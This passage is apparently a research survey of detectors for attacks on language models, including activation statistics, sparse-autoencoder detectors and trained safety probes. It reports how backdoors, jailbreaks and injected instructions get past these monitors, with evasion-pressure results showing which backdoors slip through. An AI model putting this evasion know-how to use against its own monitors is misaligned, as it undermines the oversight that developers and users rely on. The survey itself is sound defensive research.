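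Training-free statistics can also depend on features that accompany an attack but aren't necessary to it. One detector in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* broke each image down into patterns of variation and flagged unusual amounts of the rarest ones. It worked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero in genuine images, and the attacks had altered them slightly without needing to. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs without such borders, the researchers could find no difference between altered and genuine images.

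A researcher can look for this weakness by changing the model's activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the behavior disappears. If it persists, the probe is probably detecting only a correlate of the behavior. If it disappears, the case for the probe is stronger, but the model may still have another way of producing the behavior that the probe does not detect.

### One-class and two-class classifiers in older tests

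Experiments on files, emails and images give the enclosure argument some support, although some of the most striking figures come from attacks on a different classifier. Barni and colleagues trained classifiers to detect resizing, filtering and contrast adjustment in photographs. Without an attack, the two-class classifier had an AUROC of 1.00 on all three tasks, while a one-class classifier trained only on untouched photographs scored between 0.95 and 0.99.

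The one-class classifier was also more sensitive to harmless changes. At the heaviest image compression tested, its accuracy at recognizing resized photographs fell to 71%, compared with 90% for the two-class classifier.

They then attacked the two-class classifier with full knowledge of it, using 100 images for each task, and evaded it every time. Only 1%, 4% and 20% of the same altered images got past the one-class classifier, which suggests that an attack on one classifier often fails against the other. The researchers never attacked this one-class classifier alone, so the low rates don't measure how well a one-class classifier resists an attacker who knows about it.

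Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, made a fairer comparison because they aimed a separate attack at each classifier. Their main proposal combines one-class and two-class classifiers, but they also tested each kind alone, judging performance only at false positive rates up to 1%. For PDF malware, the two-class classifier was better at first, but the one-class classifier overtook it once the attacker could make enough changes to a file. For spam, the one-class classifiers detected very little even without an attack. They attribute this to the strict limit on false alarms and the large number of features, which was 500, while a layer of Llama-3-8B has about eight times as many.

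*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to explain why enclosing the legitimate inputs helps. Suppose every input has N features, each either 0 or 1, and every feature of a legitimate input is 1. A classifier that encloses the legitimate inputs accepts only that combination, so a random guess gets past it with probability 1/2^N, or one in 1,024 if N is 10. A classifier that checks only one feature accepts half of all random guesses.

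They also tested the idea with an automated attacker that could submit inputs and learn only whether the classifier accepted them. The figures below give the share of attack inputs that got through.

| Data | One-class classifier | Two-class classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 2 features | 56% | 89% |
| Artificial, 10 features | 4% | 99% |
| Mouse movements of humans and bots, 26 features | 88% | 99% |

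On average, the one-class classifier let through 46 percentage points fewer attacks. Most of this gap comes from the artificial data, where the designers placed the two classes far apart in every feature. On the real data, the one-class classifier still failed against most attacks.

Sethi and colleagues also point out that enclosing the legitimate data has a drawback once an attacker succeeds. In their simple model, any input that gets past the enclosing classifier is identical to a legitimate one, so the defender cannot retrain the classifier to exclude it. An input that evades the single-feature classifier usually still differs from legitimate inputs in other ways, which the defender can use to recover. In their experiments, too, the attacks on one-class classifiers ended up much closer to the legitimate data. A statistic that is harder to evade may therefore also be harder to repair after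 an attacker evades it.

All of these tests gave the attacker fairly direct control over the features, and none used the activations of a language model. The one-class classifiers also fitted boundaries that can follow the shape of the data, while the boundary set by a Mahalanobis distance is always an ellipsoid. The tests support the general idea that enclosure makes evasion harder, but they are weak evidence about how much it would help a statistic computed from activations.

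### Why robust detection is hard for both kinds

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that, for small changes to an input, detecting an attack is closer in difficulty to classifying the input correctly than it seems. The proof applies to any detector, whether trained or statistical.

The theorem concerns a classifier that either labels an input or rejects it as suspicious. It uses a measure of the distance between two inputs, such as the size of the change to an image. The system is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr shows that any such system yields an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2 of x.

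The new classifier runs the original system on a possibly altered input z and uses the label if the system gives one. If the system rejects z, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and uses that input's label.

To see why this works, suppose z is an altered version of x and lies within ε/2 of it:

1. If the system labels z directly, the label is correct, because z is also within ε of x.
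2. If the system rejects z, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x.
3. Any accepted input y that the search finds satisfies d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The system is robust at distance ε, so its label for y is correct.

The search may have to examine an enormous number of inputs, so nobody could use this classifier in practice, but it is still useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, again by an impractical search. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

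Tramèr used the theorem to examine 14 published detectors for altered images. For each, he calculated how well a classifier could perform at half the distance if the detector's reported results were correct. In 12 cases, that performance was far better than that of any classifier researchers had built.

Two of the detectors in that group were discussed earlier. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* reported a false positive rate of at most 20% and a miss rate of at most 19% on CIFAR-10 images with changes of size 4, and the underlying classifier was wrong on 5% of unaltered images. Even if those errors never overlapped, the system would be robust on at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56% of images. That implies a classifier with 56% accuracy against changes of size 2, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached only 10%. For *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting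 Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, which uses Mahalanobis distances, the implied accuracy was 81% and the best known was 59%.

The reported results could still be right if a detector contained an unnoticed breakthrough, or if slow classifiers are much easier to build than fast ones. Tramèr doubts that extra computing time helps much, because the main obstacle to robust classification seems to be a shortage of data rather than computing power. The results are more likely due to weak testing, since most of the papers tried only fixed attacks and later researchers broke many of the detectors.

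Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. One classifier was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when each pixel value could change by up to 4/255. A detector with guarantees against changes twice as large reached 37%.

The theorem is much less informative about prompts. To apply it, one could treat the model's choice to answer or refuse as the label, a flag as the rejection, and the number of word edits between two prompts as the distance. If a system handled every change of up to ten words, there would then also be a slow refusal rule that handled every change of up to five.

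But small edits affect prompts differently from images. Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so the correct label may change within any useful distance. Someone writing a jailbreak can also rewrite the whole prompt, so a guarantee against ten-word edits would not cover most attacks. Tramèr notes a related difficulty with images. The proof does not apply when the attacker replaces one patch, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey the inequality in step 3.

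The theory still gives a reason to be suspicious when a simple detector appears to solve a problem that more direct methods have failed to solve. This applies equally to a trained probe and to a distance from the average.

### The ten image detectors of 2017

The best-known early test of both kinds is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten detectors for altered images. Four were trained on examples of attacks. Another four measured some property of images or activations and, at least in their basic form, needed no such examples. Carlini and Wagner first tested each detector against an attacker who did not know about it, then tested those that showed some promise against an attacker who knew everything about them.

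"Distortion" in the table means how much the attacker had to alter an image, compared with attacking an unprotected classifier. "Digits" refers to MNIST and "photos" to CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Kind | Attacker unaware of the detector | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images | Trained | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always succeeded, with about 10% more distortion |
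| Separate network reading the image | Trained | Caught 98% on digits | Always succeeded, with about 10% more distortion |
| Network reading inner layers | Trained | Caught 81% on photos, with 28% false positives | Succeeded, with 34% more distortion |
| Linear classifiers on inner layers | Trained | First classifier caught 62% on digits, with 37% false positives | Not needed |
| Rare patterns of variation in the image | Statistical | Worked on digits but not photos | Succeeded on digits |
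| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Statistical | Detected nothing | Not needed |
| Density of training images nearby, in activations | Statistical | Worked on digits but not photos | Succeeded on digits, with 86% more distortion |
| Variation in the answer when parts of the network switch off at random | Statistical | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on photos | Succeeded 98% of the time, with 80% more distortion on digits and several times more on photos |

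The other two defenses simplified or blurred the image before classifying it, and neither was harder for a fully informed attacker to beat than an ordinary classifier.

Every detector failed, but some forced the attacker to distort the image more than others did. The researchers judged the detectors that used an additional neural network to be the least effective, and the two that required the most distortion to evade were both statistical. This is some of the clearest early evidence in favor of statistics, although it comes from small image classifiers and attackers who had to keep their changes small.

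Of the two successful statistics, the density score did well only on digits. On photos, altered images scored as more typical than the originals 80% of the time, so the detector could not have worked at any threshold. The score that relied on random switching held up better on photos. The researchers credited the randomness, which kept an attacker from preparing for one fixed version of the network. A Mahalanobis distance or a token-likelihood filter has no such randomness unless its designer adds it, and a designer could add it to a probe too.

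## How have training-free statistics held up?

Training-free statistics have caught many fixed attacks on language models without labeled examples, but they raise many false alarms, and an informed attacker can evade them. The best evidence concerns backdoors. A model supplier who knew the detector could easily hide backdoors from a statistic computed from one layer. A statistic computed from every layer was much harder to evade, but one of three backdoors still got past it most of the time at the highest evasion pressure tested. A related detector did worse on jailbreaks, missing every prompt in a test where the attacker wasn't trying to evade it.

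### How Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting scores a prompt

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (Min and colleagues) assumes that a model's activations change smoothly from layer to layer on ordinary prompts and jump when an attack redirects the computation. It computes a score in four steps from the activations for the prompt's last token.

1. **Differences between layers.** If h_ℓ is the list of activations at layer ℓ, the method computes δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ. In Llama-3-8B this gives 32 lists of 4,096 numbers.
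2. **A distance for each layer.** It compares each number in δ_ℓ with that number's average μ and spread σ on ordinary prompts, and combines the results: s_ℓ = √[Σ((δ − μ)/σ)²]. This is the diagonal form of the Mahalanobis distance, which ignores correlations.
3. **A distance across layers.** It converts each s_ℓ into z_ℓ, the number of spreads by which it differs from its own average. A second Mahalanobis distance then combines the layers: D = √[zᵀ P z], where P is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the layer scores after Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
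4. **A threshold.** It flags the prompt if D exceeds a value set from 200 ordinary examples, and the user gets a fixed safe message instead of an answer.

With shrinkage, 200 examples are enough to estimate how 32 layer scores vary together, and these correlations can change D substantially. Suppose a model has two layers whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary prompts. D is 2.1 if both scores are two spreads above average, but 6.3 if one is two spreads above and the other two spreads below, because ordinary prompts almost never produce that combination.

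An example used to estimate the covariance matrix looks slightly more ordinary than a new prompt would. To correct for this, Min and colleagues leave out each of the 200 examples in turn, estimate the matrix from the other 199, and score the omitted one. They set the threshold at the value that 10% of these scores exceed.

The false positive rate in their backdoor tests was 12% to 16%, above that target. They attribute this to the small sample. Another possible cause is that each example is left out only in the third step, so the averages and spreads in the second step still include it.

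The method needs no labels to calibrate, but labels influenced its design. The researchers compared 16 possible signals on Llama-3-8B and found that the change between layers best separated prompts that triggered a backdoor from clean ones.

### Results on fixed attacks

For the backdoor tests, Min and colleagues used seven kinds of backdoor, each with two target behaviors, refusing harmless requests and answering with negative sentiment. They planted each of these 14 combinations in four open models, for 56 cases in all. The table averages the 14 combinations for each model.

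| Model | Attack success rate without the detector | With the detector | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.6% | 9.4% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.0% | 6.8% | 15.6% |

The paper's main averages for the last two models are lower, at 4.2% and 1.3%, because they leave out one backdoor from each. About 77% of the attacks using those two backdoors got past the detector. The affected models also gave backdoor-like answers to clean prompts, so the activations on triggered and clean prompts nearly overlapped.

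Leaving them out is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well the method finds dormant backdoors, and a buyer might notice such a model in ordinary testing. But the two cases show that a statistic depends heavily on the model behaving normally during calibration.

The researchers then applied the same method to jailbreaks, using the original models without backdoors. The table shows the share of prompts the detector flagged.

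| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play templates | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful requests with machine-generated gibberish | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful requests without any disguise | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Ordinary prompts (false positives) | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On Llama-3-8B, the detector flagged undisguised harmful requests only about twice as often as ordinary prompts. It seems to respond more to a jailbreak's strange form than to its harmful content. That could be a serious weakness against an attacker who writes naturally, just as a token-likelihood filter fails on fluent prompts. The results for Qwen2.5-14B are much better, although part of the improvement may come from a threshold that flagged 22% of ordinary prompts.

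To test prompt injection, the researchers added instructions to 100 emails and 100 programming questions. The detector flagged every added text instruction on all four models. On Llama-3-8B, adding an instruction to one email raised its score from 3.5 to 19.0, above the threshold of about 5.2.

Added code was harder to detect among programming questions, where code is normal. The detector caught 43% of it on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2-9B and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

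Min and colleagues found that the detector wasn't simply responding to longer prompts, since longer additions raised the score less. However, they compared the altered prompts only with untouched ones, so an email with a harmless but odd addition, such as a pasted error message, might also get a high score. The injected instructions also came from fixed templates, so the perfect result is weak evidence that the detector would catch instructions written to blend in.

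The calibration examples also have to match the prompts the detector will be used on. A general set of instructions did not work for emails or code, so the researchers calibrated separately for each. *TrajGuard* reached a 95% detection rate in tests by Liu and colleagues, but they expect a similar problem in specialized fields such as medicine or law, where it may need new reference data.

Even with matched data, 200 calibration examples are too few to reliably set the very low false positive rate that a busy service needs, because only two of them would lie above even a 1% cutoff. The published results use thresholds chosen for a 10% false positive rate, so they don't show how many attacks the method would catch at a rate low enough for such a service.

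### How much labeled examples would help

Min and colleagues compared their statistic with LLMScan, a supervised detector. LLMScan measures how a model's computation changes when a layer is skipped or a token is replaced, and gives those measurements to a small neural network. Training the network requires labeled examples of each attack on each model. The measurements require running the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, while the statistic adds less than 0.1% to the compute needed to run it once.

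They ran both detectors on the jailbreaks and the undisguised harmful requests. LLMScan had the higher AUROC, but the average gap varied by model.

| Model | Average AUROC gap | Gap on undisguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The largest gaps are for undisguised requests. LLMScan scored at least 0.98 on these for every model, so the models' internal computation contains information about harm even where the statistic does not detect it.

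Min and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as models grow. The comparison between the two Qwen2.5 models supports this, because they belong to the same family and differ mainly in size. The other comparisons are weaker evidence, since Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B are nearly the same size but have quite different gaps.

The comparison also favors LLMScan because its network was trained on 70% of the examples of each attack and tested on the other 30%, so the test included no unfamiliar attacks. The gap therefore measures how much labels help when they cover the attack being detected.

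A second comparison, on backdoors in Llama-3-8B, is closer to what a defender would face. The researchers trained several classifiers on the layer scores, each time leaving out one kind of backdoor and testing on it. The attack success rate was 5.6% against the best classifier and 9.4% against the statistic. Labels from other backdoors therefore helped with a new one, but the difference was only 3.8 percentage points.

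### A supplier who knows the detector

None of those attackers knew about the detector. Min and colleagues also tested a supplier who used full knowledge of the method while planting three backdoors in Llama-3-8B. The supplier tried three levels of evasion pressure, the weight training gives to keeping the detector's score low. The researchers compared the full detector with a version that reads only the third-to-last layer.

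Without any evasion pressure, both detectors caught every attack. The table gives the attack success rate against each detector as the pressure rose.

| Backdoor trigger | Detector | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | All layers | 0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Single word | One layer | 27.5% | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| Longer phrase | All layers | 0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Longer phrase | One layer | 0% | 98.5% | 97.0% |
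| Instruction | All layers | 0% | 0% | 76.5% |
| Instruction | One layer | 0% | 35.0% | 100% |

A supplier can choose which backdoor to plant, so the highest evasion rate at each pressure matters most. From the lowest pressure to the highest, that rate was 0%, 0%, 15.5% and 76.5% for the all-layer detector, and 0%, 27.5%, 98.5% and 100% for the one-layer detector. Reading every layer made evasion considerably harder but did not prevent it.

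This advantage barely appeared in fixed tests. Across the 14 fixed backdoors in Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 9.4% against the all-layer detector and 9.7% against the one-layer detector. On Gemma-2-9B, the one-layer detector was slightly better, at 0.1% compared with 0.7%. A developer who saw only these results could have concluded that one layer was enough.

In the fixed tests, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a large difference between reading all layers (0.9%) and reading one (14.2%). Its backdoors were often clearest in middle layers, which the one-layer detector did not read. The best layer also depends on the kind of attack. In these tests, jailbreaks stood out most in early layers, injected instructions mainly in middle layers, and backdoors in middle or late layers. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore has a good reason to read all layers.

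Reading more layers makes an anomaly in a single layer harder to detect, just as adding coordinates does for any Mahalanobis distance. With 32 independent layer scores and a false positive rate of 10%, one abnormal score has to be about 3.5 standard deviations from its average before the all-layer detector flags the prompt half the time. A detector that reads only that layer flags any score more than 1.28 standard deviations above average. This may help explain why one of the fixed backdoors in Llama-3-8B succeeded 30% of the time against the all-layer detector but 0.5% of the time against the one-layer detector.

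Min and colleagues argue that the all-layer detector holds up better because hiding a backdoor at every depth is much harder than hiding it at one. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of layers. They compared 32 layers with one and tested no number in between. The all-layer score also uses correlations between layers, which aren't available to a one-layer score, and these could explain part of its advantage.

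The one-layer results suggest that the success rate was low because the detector caught the attacks, not because evasion pressure had broken the backdoor. The researchers describe a supplier who trained only against the all-layer score, so the results for both detectors probably come from the same models. If so, the single-word backdoor still worked at least 97% of the time at pressure 2, and the all-layer detector caught most of those attacks. The one-layer detector would then have failed against backdoors trained to evade only the all-layer score.

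The same reasoning casts doubt on the researchers' view that the supplier was approaching a limit. Two of the backdoors gained little as the pressure rose from 2 to 5, and the researchers suggest that more pressure would stop them from working. But at pressure 5 both still succeeded at least 90% of the time against the one-layer detector, so they were not close to that point. The third went from complete failure to 76.5% over the same range, but the researchers ran no tests in between to show where the change happened.

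The experiment covered one model and one target behavior. The supplier changed only a small set of added weights and would have had more freedom if it had retrained the whole model. The results also don't apply to users, who control only the prompt. Min and colleagues leave informed jailbreaks and prompt injections to future work. Derya and Sunar test Representation Trajectory Verification against an informed user who knows the method's average, covariance matrix and threshold but can't change the model or the calibration data.

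### A detector that missed every jailbreak

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on jailbreaks using a different design that also learns only from safe data. The design addresses the problem that distances become less informative when there are thousands of coordinates. They argue that similar inputs use only a small, shared set of the concepts a model can represent, so a detector can ignore the rest.

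To find those concepts, they train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a list of activations as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. For an 8-billion-parameter model, about 4,096 activations become 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 are active for a typical input. The detector's simpler version then works as follows:

1. It sorts about 165,000 safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters with similar features and records the center of each.
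2. It keeps only the features that are most often active on safe examples, between 25 and 400 depending on the model.
3. It assigns a new input to the nearest cluster and adds up how far each of the kept features is from that cluster's center.

If a center has the values 3, 0 and 1 on three kept features and a new input has 5, 0 and 2, the score is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The method is unsupervised but not training-free, because the autoencoder requires training. It uses the last token of the model's answer, so unlike Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, it cannot flag an input before the model responds.

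Chen and colleagues tested it on requests for harmful content, hateful language, and jailbreaks from eight attack methods. They compared it with an ordinary Mahalanobis distance and with a linear probe trained on labeled unsafe examples. Recall is reported at a 5% false positive rate, and both measures are averages over the three categories.

| Model | AUROC: local sparsity | AUROC: Mahalanobis | AUROC: probe | Recall: local sparsity | Recall: Mahalanobis | Recall: probe |
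|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.982 | 28.7% | 26.4% | 87.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 | 67.5% | 45.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 | 45.7% | 40.9% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 | 42.9% | 45.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 | 53.5% | 42.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 | 26.4% | 64.1% | 94.2% |

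The new detector usually had a slightly higher AUROC than the Mahalanobis distance. A second version, which fits extra weights for most models' clusters, had recall between 36% and 72%.

AUROC understates the practical gap between the probe and the training-free statistics. On Llama-3-8B, the probe's AUROC is only 0.035 higher than the local-sparsity detector's, but the probe catches twice as many unsafe inputs at the same false positive rate.

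These results also weaken the idea that labels matter steadily less as models grow. The gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the probe is largest for the smallest model, at 0.23, but it is smaller for Llama-3-8B (0.06) than for the larger GPT-oss-20B (0.15) and Gemma-4-26B (0.08).

The detector also depends on labels more than its design suggests. Chen and colleagues chose settings such as the number of clusters and the number of kept features by comparing AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. In one set of tests, increasing the number of kept features from 50 to 200 raised AUROC from 0.38 to 0.915 on Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 0.875 to 0.748 on GPT-oss-20B. A developer with only safe data could not directly tell which setting to use.

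The detector also raised more false alarms on new kinds of harmless input. The researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe inputs, then tried two harmless collections absent from training: everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary conversations with an assistant. The detector flagged 12% of these inputs on GPT-oss-20B, 16% on Llama-3-8B, and between 62% and 92% on the other four models.

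A small number of labels largely fixed this. The researchers adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new harmless ones, and the false positive rate on the new collections fell to 4.1% or less. The corrected detector performed about as well as a supervised probe in the same test, but the labels made it partly supervised.

Chen and colleagues ran a jailbreak attack on two models with the detector set to the threshold they would use in deployment. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful behaviors on Llama-3-8B and 47 of 50 on Qwen2-1.5B. The detector flagged none of the 50 on either model. If its true detection rate for this attack were 6%, it would miss all 50 less than 5% of the time.

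The researchers say they expected a fixed detector to fail against an adaptive attack, and they claim only to detect new unsafe inputs from attackers who are not adapting to it. But this attacker tried only to get past the model's refusals and never used the detector's score. The result therefore bears on their claim, which covers jailbreaks written without knowledge of the detector.

They explain the failure by noting that AUROC is measured on a fixed set of inputs, while an attacker can keep changing an input until its score falls below the threshold. That would explain the result if the attacker had been selecting for low scores, but the attacker wasn't. It seems more likely that this attack leads to answers whose activations look ordinary.

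Another of the paper's findings fits this explanation: safe and unsafe inputs in the same cluster activate almost the same features, with a median overlap of at least 94% on every model. The inputs differ in how strongly they activate those features. The score therefore doesn't depend on any feature that only harmful answers have, and a successful jailbreak may not have to change much to look safe.

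### When unusual behavior looks ordinary

A statistic can also fail without an attack, if a model behaves unusually without producing unusual activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled test of this. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The detector had to identify when a model was using the faulty rule.

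The detectors learned from easy questions with four names from the first group, for which the model answered normally. The test used hard questions and names that the detectors had not seen. This was demanding because a detector had to flag the faulty rule without also flagging harder questions or new names.

The table gives the best AUROC for each kind of task, among detectors that learned only from the trusted examples.

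| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.98 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.76 | 0.74 |

These figures overstate how well a detector chosen in advance would do, because the researchers tried many detectors and the table shows the one that scored best. A plain Mahalanobis distance on the activations averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama.

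Some of the low scores come from problems with the model and the tasks rather than the detectors. Llama never learned to behave differently on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. In the population and science tasks, the correct answer was also almost always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones, so normal behavior looked very different in the test.

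The clearest failure is on sentiment. The researchers report that the models did learn the faulty rule for this task, but Mahalanobis distance scored an average of only 0.60 on Mistral and 0.53 on Llama.

Detectors could also succeed for the wrong reason. Mistral barely learned the faulty rule for modular arithmetic, but detectors still separated the two groups of prompts almost perfectly, and they may have been responding to the names. In an earlier version with only one name of each kind, detection was easier on most tasks, which also suggests that the detectors relied on the names.

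Changing the formula made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis distance's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of a method based on local density, and at 0.99 with those of a method that counted new features from a sparse autoencoder. Detectors generally worked when the average activations for the two kinds of behavior were far apart relative to their spread, and never worked well when the averages were very close. A better formula probably can't help much if the activations hardly differ.

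More data helped in some cases. One method compared the trusted examples with a large batch of unlabeled test prompts, looking for directions in which the test prompts varied more than expected. It averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, and on sentiment it scored 0.98 and 0.79. A defender could use this method to review past traffic, but it would not stop the first unusual case because it needs a collection of such cases to detect them.

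Min and colleagues found a similar limit with Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting. On questions about common misconceptions, it was close to chance at predicting when a model would answer wrongly, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models. The method measures only how far the layer scores are from the average, and the scores for wrong answers varied more than those for right answers but were not consistently farther from it.

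The experiments with quirky models included one trained probe, which learned to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. The researchers hoped it would also recognize a model using a faulty rule. It averaged 0.64 on Mistral, well below the 0.82 of the Mahalanobis distance, and did no better than guessing on most of the arithmetic tasks. Labels gave LLMScan and the probe of Chen and colleagues a clear advantage when they described the behavior being tested. The labels here described misconceptions instead, and the Mahalanobis distance did better without any labels.

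## How have trained probes held up?

Trained probes catch many fixed attacks, and their designers have repaired some of their failures on unfamiliar input, but an attacker who targets a probe directly can still defeat it. Two newer methods try to prevent this, one by giving the detector a secret key and the other by using probes to train the model itself. Both gave better results in tests where the attacker could not target the deployed detector.

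### Recognizing a harmful request and predicting a harmful answer

A designer can train a probe to recognize harmful requests or to predict harmful answers. Models often refuse harmful requests, and in those cases only the first kind of probe should flag the prompt.

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both abilities in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They read activations at every layer and at four positions: the middle of the prompt, its last token, the first token of the answer, and the average of the first eight answer tokens.

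They also compared two ways of training probes. In the indirect version, probes learned to recognize harmful requests and refusals from general examples, and the researchers then used the probes' scores to predict harmful answers. In the direct version, a logistic probe learned from 600 prompts labeled by whether the model's own answer was harmful. The table gives AUROC for the best layer and position, followed by results from a later test with a stricter design.

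| Model | Harmful request | Harmful answer, indirect training | Harmful answer, direct training | Harmful answer, later test | Later test, harmful requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.999 | 0.776 | 0.866 | 0.983 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.999 | 0.864 | 0.929 | 0.899 | 0.810 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.922 | 0.938 | 0.898 |

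The probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly but were worse at predicting harmful answers. Waiting for the answer to begin barely helped, changing the AUROC for harmful answers by less than 0.01 in the three models with repeated runs.

The first test had two flaws. The prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test data. For the later test, Li and colleagues gave every prompt the same number, kept all repeats of a request in either the training or the test data, and chose the layer in advance. The probe read only the last token of the prompt, so it made its prediction before the model wrote anything.

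The two probes can correctly give different scores to the same exchange. In one example, a prompt asked Llama for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refused. The probe for harmful requests gave a score of 0.998, and the probe for harmful answers gave 0.069.

The last column of the table is the most informative because every prompt in that comparison was harmful, so a probe that detected only harmful requests could do no better than chance. But each model gave only 42 to 174 harmful answers to the 1,000 prompts, so the estimates are imprecise. For Qwen3-8B, the 95% interval on the full set runs from 0.807 to 0.947. The labels came from other language models, which may share the same errors.

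The theoretical argument for probes requires that a probe measure something the behavior depends on. A probe that predicts harmful answers comes closer to meeting this requirement, but its predictions don't show that the behavior depends on what it measures. Li and colleagues compared three methods of estimating how much a direction in the activations affects behavior, and the methods did not agree closely enough to meet the study's standard on any of the four models.

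The same difficulty appears in deployed systems. Alfano and colleagues' probe for Beam had higher recall on harmful requests than on harmful assistance from the model, although the gap narrowed at the more sensitive setting.

### Long prompts and other unfamiliar input

A probe can also fail on prompts that differ from its training examples in ways unrelated to evasion. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for Gemini on 3,175 prompts, almost all short, then tested them on much longer ones. The long harmless prompts were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks contained a harmful request within a similar amount of code.

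The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed and the share of long harmless prompts that it flagged. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on separate data, with a heavy penalty for false alarms.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
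| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 7.8% |
| Highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Dilution explains why the linear probe missed nearly every long attack. The attention probe also takes an average, and it missed almost as many.

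Using the highest-scoring tokens solves the dilution problem but gives harmless prompts more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-ten-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about an 8.6% chance of triggering the detector. The 10-token design, which discounts isolated high scores, had far fewer false alarms.

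Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well overall as using the better pooling rules with only short prompts, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The pooling rules mainly help when deployment differs from training. On ordinary classification tasks where test data resembled the training data, the attention probe did as well as any of the newer designs.

None of the probes handled multi-turn attacks well. These conversations begin innocently and become harmful over several turns, and the training data included only 41 of them. The 10-token design missed about twice as many of these attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text.

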